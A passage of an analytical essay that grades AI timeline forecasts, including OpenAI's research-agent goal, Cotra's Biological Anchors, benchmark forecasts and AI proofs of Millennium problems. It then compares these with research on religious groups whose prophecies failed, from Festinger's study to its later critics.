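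The definition also gives no success rate, so a system "can" carry out three-day tasks whether it completes one in twenty or nineteen in twenty. OpenAI's published figures help show where its system falls in that range, but mostly for much shorter tasks.

In September, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

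This is far from working alone for days. As a rough calculation, if a three-day task consists of eight three-hour parts, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each, it will finish the whole task about once in 500 attempts. The true rate must be higher, because agents can correct earlier mistakes and a task that starts well is likely to continue well. But the gap is so large that "autonomous" would have been hard to defend. "Under human direction" is believable because a person can step in whenever a part fails.

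Success rates can also understate progress, because researchers will probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's research agents were logging 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. This figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, but researchers would be unlikely to keep using them so heavily if they were useless.

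OpenAI therefore met the goal on its own definition, but probably not on the one reported in March. At a company event on 29 September, Altman said without such qualifications, *'We now have an AI research intern'*, which Constantin (2026) used as a headline. OpenAI could avoid the same dispute in March 2028 by publishing a list of tasks, a required success rate and the name of an outside judge well before the deadline. It would also need to distinguish failure from deliberate delay, because it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

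### Effects on credibility and policy

The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview in May 2025, a month after it came out. Marcus dismissed it as a "work of fiction". Both reactions came before the scenario's dates were revised, so they don't show whether the revisions affected trust in it.

Outsiders' opinions of the dates tended to follow the latest news. When the January revision appeared, the risk specialist Malcolm Murray told the Irish Examiner that many people were moving their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. OpenAI's November figures support his point about unevenness, but by then many forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. There seems to be no public survey or experiment on whether readers trust Kokotajlo's group less for changing its mind or more for publishing the changes.

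Some policies don't rely on a date. Anthropic's safety rules, for example, set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that it might be about to reach the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the public version of that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A threshold like this can't lapse as a date can, but the argument becomes whether it has been crossed rather than when it will be, and the company holds most of the evidence.

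## Forecasts that AI progress overtook

A forecast can also fail because AI reaches the milestone long before the predicted date or does something a sceptic had thought out of reach. No deadline passes in these cases, so a judge has to check how much probability the forecaster gave to AI succeeding so early.

### The Biological Anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In her report, *Biological Anchors*, she made several guesses at how many calculations it would take to train such a transformative system, including one based on the computing power of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that training possible. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023)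 gives the model's probability of transformative AI as roughly 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual improvement compounds to a 14-fold gain, and 200% to a 59,000-fold gain.

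Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. But most of the error came from the source, since even 68% is far below 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and this image task was easy.

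With the newer data, Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030. In his retrospective, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. His finding about the inputs is solid. AGI had not arrived when the retrospective came out, though, so he was comparing her forecast with other forecasts, and his verdict on the date is provisional. Cotra's model gave transformative AI about a one-in-twelve chance of arriving by 2030.

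Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Her later corrections have been unusually prompt. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. Within two months a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the same blog, she called her forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She corrected herself openly, but the new guess is far outside her original range, which shows that the range was too narrow.

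Her critics have a mixed record too. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021 and expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s. According to the retrospective, no such approach had appeared by 2026, so he seems to have been right that the forecast was too late but wrong about why. A blogger called Nostalgebraist objected mainly to how the forecast handled the falling price of computing, but he identified its real weakness in a side remark that readers should distrust its forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that the model used single values where it needed ranges, which makes very early and very late dates look less likely than they are.

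In his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting a median forecast of about thirty years control its funding and publicity, and invited insiders to prove him wrong. One commenter accepted the thirty-year figure but said it hardly affected grants for technical research, because funders prefer to prepare for scenarios where AI arrives early, which they can influence more. Another, who had worked on Davidson's model predicting earlier dates, said its basic argument existed by December 2021, before ChatGPT.

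Yudkowsky refused to credit the funder for conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. A judge grading the forecast should count that 10%, just as they would count the 80% chance that an event won't happen in its most likely year when a forecaster gives that year 20%. But Yudkowsky was mainly complaining about what the organisation did with its forecast, and only its grant records could show whether he was right.

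### Scores on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best scores on four standard tests. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video test, but somewhat too high on a test that uses images designed to fool the system.

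The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The winning system, Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts closed. Had it come out a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly optimistic. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they were about three years too slow in either case.

Steinhardt admitted that he had also underestimated progress, since he had found the forecasters' numbers for MATH surprisingly high. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts, called his prediction "quite poor". The forecasting website had limited how widely he could spread his probabilities, but he estimated a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

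Steinhardt then registered forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th, so he had guessed slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites both figures as evidence that forecasters had underestimated progress again, although Steinhardt had overestimated progress on MATH.

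The professional forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. AI experts in a separate tournament did better than he had expected. He suggests this was partly because he had based his expectations on hallway conversations, whereas tournament participants gave written numbers and were offered a small reward for accuracy.

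### The gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
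|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same improvement in language models, so the true ratio is much lower. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by less than 4 to 1.

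Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the specialists. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

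### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI and two partner groups studied 421 people who had forecast AI progress for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
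| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on software faults and public concern, and were close on two other tests. They underestimated revenue most. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because even tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

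Cotra came third in this survey. Unlike the median forecaster, she overestimated most of the test scores. She also underestimated revenue and wrote that she had "completely bombed" that question. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accuracy about the next year did little to help decide whose AGI date to believe.

### Limits that sceptics declared

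Sceptics more often describe what AI cannot do than give a date. Hubert Dreyfus wrote in his 1965 report that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. He responded that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers could not play chess.

Dreyfus's wording supports him, but he had also argued that programs which relied on counting through the alternatives would stall, because he thought strong players notice the important part of the board without doing so. Deep Blue won the 1997 match largely by counting. Dreyfus may have been right about people, but he and his opponent Herbert Simon both underestimated how far a machine could get by counting.

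Recent claims about language models are often as hard to grade. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models. The remark included no date or probability, and Steinhardt doesn't name the speaker, so nobody can be held accountable for it.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s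 most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

Less than a year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the figure for 2030 was 20%. If the probability rose evenly between those years, the forecast reached 50% in about 2037, which was eleven years too late.

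Forecasts for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were further out. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Metaculus's central estimate was 2035 days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts, so current forecasts would probably have given a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

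Some forecasts remain open despite these results because of their resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof fails the first condition because he guided the work. Cotra had written in January that AI probably would not be able to write a paper for a top mathematics journal "from scratch" by the end of 2026. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October makes that claim very hard to maintain. But she was about 80% confident in each such claim and expected roughly one in five to be wrong.

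Gary Marcus had been more dismissive. According to Häggström, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. After the proof, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He stressed that AI could not have done it alone and that the result did not amount to AGI, then asked why it had not rescued the stock market.

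Marcus is right that the human contribution was large. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose the line of attack but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So the ambition that Marcus criticised in 2024 proved realistic, even if the AI needed an expert partner. The stock market is relevant to whether AI companies are worth their price, which Marcus often writes about, but not to what AI can prove.

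Another response, which Häggström cites, was that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. This is another example of the AI effect, and the argument is circular unless someone can show that the problem was easy without pointing to the solution. More than 150 years of failed attempts suggest that it wasn't easy. Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of AI, replied that finding much better AI algorithms might turn out to be "easier than expected" too. That is possible, but a computer can check a proof step by step, while researchers usually have to test a new algorithm with expensive experiments.

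Some people also overreacted. Within about a week of the proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but that the jump was too big.

### Blame, and the dates that pessimists don't give

Giving 2.3% to something that happens is as large an error as giving 97.7% to something that doesn't. Both get a Brier score of about 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. Forecasters seem to get unequal public blame for the two errors. The retrospective on Cotra's report calls it "incredibly prescient" in many ways while judging its main date to be off by twenty years, but newspapers treated a delay of two and a half years in Kokotajlo's forecast as a retreat. These are only two cases, and a specialist blog and a newspaper have different readers, so the comparison is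 suggestive at best.

There are plausible reasons for such a difference. People notice when something they were promised is missing, but when it arrives early, the news is about the thing itself rather than the mistaken forecast. Late arrivals also have identifiable victims, such as the customers who paid Tesla for self-driving. An early arrival mainly harms people by leaving them unprepared, and that harm is hard to trace to any one forecast. Yudkowsky's complaint against Open Philanthropy is a rare attempt to trace it.

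Pessimists also publish fewer forecasts that can turn out wrong. Someone who thinks a milestone is impossible has no reason to name a year for it. Suppose four experts publish forecasts that a milestone will arrive within ten years, while six others think it will never happen and publish nothing. If it arrives after fifteen years, the record will contain four failed forecasts, all too optimistic, even though those four experts were closer to the truth than the other six.

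People who expect AI early also sometimes keep their dates private. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, who took the possibility of early AI seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that sharing this view publicly would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. The published record therefore lacks some early dates as well, though probably far fewer.

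The best evidence of pessimists' errors comes from tournaments and surveys that ask everyone for a number, because even someone who thinks an event is practically impossible can answer 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median among the five AI specialists who answered was 9%.

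## What research on failed prophecies found

Commentators who compare AI forecasters with religious groups whose prophecies failed usually have *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) in mind. The three psychologists secretly joined a small group near Chicago that expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954. They reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed as firmly as before and began trying to convert others. Researchers who studied other groups have mostly not found this pattern, and papers from Festinger's archive suggest that it hardly occurred in the Chicago group either.

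### The theory and its five conditions

Leon Festinger was developing the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence. Suppose a man resigns from his job because he expects the world to end, and it doesn't. He could reduce the discomfort by giving up the prophecy, but he would have to admit that he resigned for nothing. Explaining the failure away hurts less, and he will find his explanation easier to believe if other people accept it. Festinger and colleagues therefore expected believers to seek converts after a prophecy failed.

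They expected this only under five conditions:

1. Believers are deeply convinced, and the belief affects what they do.
2. They have taken important steps because of it that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events refute it so clearly that believers can't deny it.
5. Believers have the support of other believers.

People find it hard to give up a belief they hold with conviction and have made sacrifices for, but they also find it hard to ignore the obvious failure of a specific prediction. Festinger and colleagues added social support to these factors because they thought an isolated believer could not withstand the disappointment.

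### Dorothy Martin's group in December 1954

Dorothy Martin, whom Festinger and colleagues called Marian Keech, was a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois. She believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They warned her of the flood and promised to rescue her followers by flying saucer the day before it. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job shortly before the predicted date because he promoted her teachings too aggressively.

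On the night of 20 December the group waited at Martin's house, and several times she sent everyone outside to meet saucers that never came. Early the next morning she announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Martin and her followers had been refusing most interviews, but now they contacted reporters themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols, hoping the saucers would arrive late. Festinger and colleagues treated the group's new interest in publicity as their main evidence that the failed prophecy had led the group to recruit.

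### What the archive adds

Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) draws on UFO magazines of the time and Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of research notes. He argues that the group had been recruiting all along, that the researchers helped produce the behaviour they reported, and that the belief soon died out.

Martin was already recording messages in April and May 1954 that told her to find followers and "spread the news", although Festinger and colleagues had described only a brief burst of publicity in August and September, followed by secrecy. They wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received Laughead's first announcement had printed it. Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a promise of a book, and found a sequel in the October issue. Martin had also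 annoyed the police and local parents by teaching her beliefs to schoolchildren.

Some of Kelly's later examples are weaker. The psychologist Henry Riecken noted on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger and colleagues could count this as a response to disappointment. However, they treated similar cases inconsistently. A man selling cemetery plots called in early December and heard more than an hour of Martin's teaching, and they included this in the quiet period. But they used an Air Force sergeant, who heard an hour and a half of it on 18 December, to illustrate the new enthusiasm.

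The group's approach to the press on 21 December was a real change, but it had other possible causes. Members had been busy preparing to leave the planet, and afterwards they had a reason to answer the newspapers that were mocking them. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, had already pointed out that the group had sought press attention before the date. The enthusiasm was also brief, as an observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting.

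The most damaging evidence in the archive concerns Riecken's part in the events. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was God's favourite son. In early December, Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement. When the saucers failed to come, Martin offered an explanation that Riecken dismissed as "pretty dense". He left the house, Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead described everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing the message that saved the prophecy.

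Kelly concludes that Riecken drove both the speech and the message. Riecken certainly influenced them, but Martin had already tried to explain the failure once without his help, so she might well have tried again. Laughead's speech also supports the idea of dissonance, since he gave his sacrifices as a reason to keep believing. But the episode can't show how believers behave when nobody is prompting them.

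Other observers strengthened the group's faith too. Elizabeth Williams invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the arrival of people like her as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. They therefore supplied much of the social support whose effects they wanted to study.

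Festinger's own accounts also conflict. In 1956 he and his co-authors wrote that of 33 people who attended the meetings in Michigan, only eight were heavily committed. A year later he wrote that Martin's followers, 25 to 30 people, had "believed completely". Kelly says the authors knew their central claims were false. The notes show they interfered far more than they admitted. That is serious, but it doesn't prove that they disbelieved their own conclusion.

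### What Martin gave up and what she kept

The group scattered within weeks. Festinger and colleagues blamed its legal troubles, because Martin had fled the threat of being committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. They may have been partly right, and no one can now separate the effects of the legal troubles and the failed prophecy. But Martin had plenty of chances to revive the belief. She later taught new followers as Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy, or of the message that cancelled it, in the 24 volumes of her teachings that those followers compiled.

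He also says that Martin recanted, which is too simple. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both redefined the prediction after it failed. Martin came closer to an admission within two years, when she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a catastrophe. Kelly found no record of the Laugheads formally recanting. In May 1955 they waited for another saucer, although a different medium had predicted that one.

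Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. They went on studying messages from space, and Martin channelled them for the rest of her career. Kelly had already argued that this is the wrong belief to track. Festinger and colleagues cited a Christian sect's failed prophecy as a historical example, and they expected its members to give up only the sect's own claims, not Christianity.

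By that standard, Martin's case counts against the theory, because she abandoned the specific prophecy within a few years at most. Gulyas's point is still relevant to whether a failed date changes a person's general view. Martin had believed in the messages before she received one about a flood, and she gave up the date much more readily than her belief in their source.

### Other groups that waited for a date

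Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden made the first attempt to repeat the study in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church, which they called the True Word, whose members expected a nuclear war. On 4 July, 135 people went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, they said God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. They reread their leader's prophecies and decided that none had promised an imminent attack. Their belief seemed as firm as ever, but they did not try to convert anyone, despite many opportunities.

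Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons why the church's members did not seek converts. Outsiders had hardly ridiculed the church, so its members felt little need to justify themselves. Members also supported one another so strongly that they did not need converts to feel sure. The second reason reverses part of the original theory, which held that support from other believers makes recruiting possible.

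Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, also contradict the recruiting claim. Kelly reports that both found that failed prophecies reduced recruiting. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review covered several predictions, and Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study looked at Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy for 1975. The Witnesses survived as an organisation, so a drop in recruiting need not mean that a group is dying out.

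The most thorough test is *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), a study of a small sect in Missoula, Montana, that had split from the Baha'i faith. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had predicted that nuclear war would start at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. The researchers began joining in the sect's activities a month before that date, with Jensen's permission. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Many had gone into debt to build them, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. He had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour "lacks Divine Guidance", so the sect clearly met all five conditions.

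The researchers waited in the shelters with the believers. As 5:55 passed, people went on with small jobs and said almost nothing, and later in the evening a large group went out to dinner without mentioning the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May, and then to 22 or 23 May. On 16 May he told his followers to "Teach as you never have before!" and offered them a box of books to hand out, but nobody took one.

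About 80 people attended the communal meal on the eve of the expected war. There were 36 on 16 May, not counting Jensen and his wife, and 11 on 27 September. Some of the original 80 were only friends and relatives, so the drop in numbers exaggerates the loss of faith. After six months, only four members of the Missoula group had rejected Jensen, though almost all the believers in other states had. By 1982 the sect was slowly recruiting again, mostly through its newer members.

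Balch and colleagues thought that communication explained why this sect was so demoralised.

| | Martin's group | True Word | Jensen's sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where members were | Mostly in one house | In shelters linked by intercom | In scattered shelters and homes in four states |
| How the leader explained the failure | Within hours, in person | To everyone together | Over several months, mostly by word of mouth |
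| Contact with reporters | As a group | As a group | Never as a group |
| Belief afterwards | Firm, according to Festinger and colleagues | Firm | Badly shaken |
| Recruiting afterwards | More, according to Festinger and colleagues | None | Almost none |

This is plausible, and it fits the contrast between Jensen's followers in Missoula and those elsewhere. But the comparison relies on the published account of Martin's group. If Kelly is right that the belief of Martin's followers soon collapsed, a quick explanation from the leader did not preserve it for long.

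Recruiting may also be too narrow a test of Festinger's theory. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complains that scholars have come to judge the theory by that one prediction. People can also reduce dissonance by explaining a failure, and both the True Word and Jensen's sect did plenty of that. But if recruiting, making excuses and quietly losing interest all count as ways of reducing dissonance, hardly any field study result could contradict the theory.

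### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Jensen's sect kept making predictions, so researchers had a rare chance to watch the same people respond to repeated failure. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty predicted dates between 1979 and 1995. Jensen predicted the nuclear war and then a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. His assistant, Neal Chase, made the other eighteen predictions, mostly about a nuclear bomb destroying New York.

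Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they issued more press releases, gave interviews and urged their followers to recruit. They used seven kinds of explanation:

- The event had happened on a spiritual level.
- It had happened physically, but in an unexpected form.
- They had miscalculated the date.
- They had made a prediction, which could be wrong, and not a prophecy, which couldn't.
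- They had a duty to warn people even though they were unsure.
- God had granted more time.
- God had been testing the believers.

Chase was especially inventive with dates. He predicted that a bomb would destroy New York in November 1992. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a conventional bomb three months later, he said that a biblical phrase, "a season and a time", accounted for the delay. In October 1994, after many more failed predictions, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

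Ordinary members responded differently. Before the comet was due, some were already using the excuses of 1980 as disclaimers, saying that Jensen was only human or that God might be testing them again. Members built no shelters this time, and the morning after the failure they went to work as usual. By the 1990s most paid little attention to the dates. One former official of the sect said, "We've been desensitized." Members still believed in Jensen's mission but spent their time on committees, a television programme and church services.

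The leaders eventually adapted too. They began predicting local disasters instead of worldwide catastrophe, asked for fewer sacrifices, and from 1993 hedged before a date as well as after it. Each change made the next failure less painful but also made the predictions less useful to anyone who might have acted on them.

Balch and colleagues conclude that dissonance theory mostly fits the leaders but not the followers, and that it doesn't address repeated failure. Even the leaders are uncertain evidence for the theory, because they had publicly endorsed the dates and may have been protecting their reputations without feeling much inner conflict. An observer who sees only what people say and do can't easily tell the difference. The sect did survive, with 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere in 1994.

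### Do groups usually survive a failed prophecy?

Melton thought that groups normally survive a failed prophecy. He argued that outsiders see only the prediction and miss the community and the much larger set of beliefs around it. After a failure, members usually reinterpret the prophecy as an invisible event, which he called spiritualisation, and repair the group through prayer, meetings and mutual encouragement, which he called reaffirmation. He built on a 1972 paper by Zygmunt, who had found that groups may admit they got the date wrong, blame someone for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton thought that groups usually ended up claiming fulfilment in the long term.

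His best example is the Millerites, an American Christian movement of about 50,000 people. Their leader, William Miller, predicted that Christ would return in 1843, then revised this to dates in 1844, the last of them 22 October. When that day passed, Miller confessed his error. Some followers set new dates, such as 1854, but fewer people accepted each one. Hiram Edson, another believer, found a more durable explanation in the Bible. He decided that 22 October was when Christ was due to enter the innermost part of the heavenly sanctuary, not leave the sanctuary. Those who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

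Festinger and colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that there were still several million Millerites. He was right that the movement had successors, but their present size is weak evidence of how many people kept their faith in 1844. A remnant of 1,000 that grew by 5% a year would have about 6.5 million members after 180 years.

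Another of his cases shows why the reinterpretation has to be impossible to check. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy but had no baby, and died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820 and lost his credibility when it didn't, while his rival John Wroe, who gave no date, was successful.

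In an influential 1999 review, Lorne Dawson agreed that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy", but warned scholars not to rely too heavily on Martin's case. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that both reviews suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose 100 groups set a date and only 20 survive its passing. If historians learn of 18 of the survivors but only eight of the 80 groups that collapsed, the survival rate among the groups they know about will be 69%, when the true rate is 20%.

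Kelly also disputes the cases. He says that of the five groups Melton used, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source reported that it no longer existed. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome in the published studies is the end of the group.

Kelly's criticism of the reviews is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how often failed prophecies destroy groups. Many small groups soon die anyway. Kelly quotes a historian of the UFO movement who found that some local saucer clubs lasted only a few months. To show that failed prophecies destroy groups, researchers would have to compare groups that set dates with similar groups that didn't. They could reduce survivorship bias by choosing groups before the predicted dates, as researchers did with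 Martin's and Jensen's. One of those groups broke up and the other shrank but lasted, but two cases are far too few to estimate a survival rate.

Kelly also found that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they base it on a leader's visions or psychic powers. A plausible explanation is that followers have much less to fall back on when their only authority is the person who made the prediction. Edson could keep the Bible and correct Miller's reading of it, and Jensen's followers could return to more than a century of Baha'i teaching. But these groups also differed in size, age and organisation, any of which could have helped them survive.

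### The laboratory evidence for dissonance

The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on the Dorothy Martin case, because psychologists have tested it mainly in experiments. In one standard design, called induced compliance, researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply tell the others to write it. The theory predicts that those who feel free will change their opinion more, because they can't tell themselves that they were made to write the essay.

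David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and published it as *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They found no significant difference in opinion between people who had a free choice and people who had little choice. People who argued against their own view ended up more favourable to the view they argued for than people who wrote a neutral essay. Dissonance could explain that, but so could persuasion, since anyone who thinks of good arguments may come to believe some of them.

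The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended cognitive dissonance theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a reply to a 2025 *New Yorker* article. They point to many other studies, in which people made difficult decisions, put effort into something or read information that contradicted their beliefs. They also object that the article left out experts' concerns about the 2024 replication. That replication tested only one design, induced compliance, so it doesn't refute the other findings. But induced compliance had also looked well supported until many laboratories tested it together, so the number of earlier studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

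They add that Festinger set out five precise conditions for the effect and never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last forever. This fairly corrects popular versions of the theory, but it does not explain why Jensen's sect, which met all five conditions, stopped recruiting.

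## Where the comparison with failed prophecy holds and where it breaks

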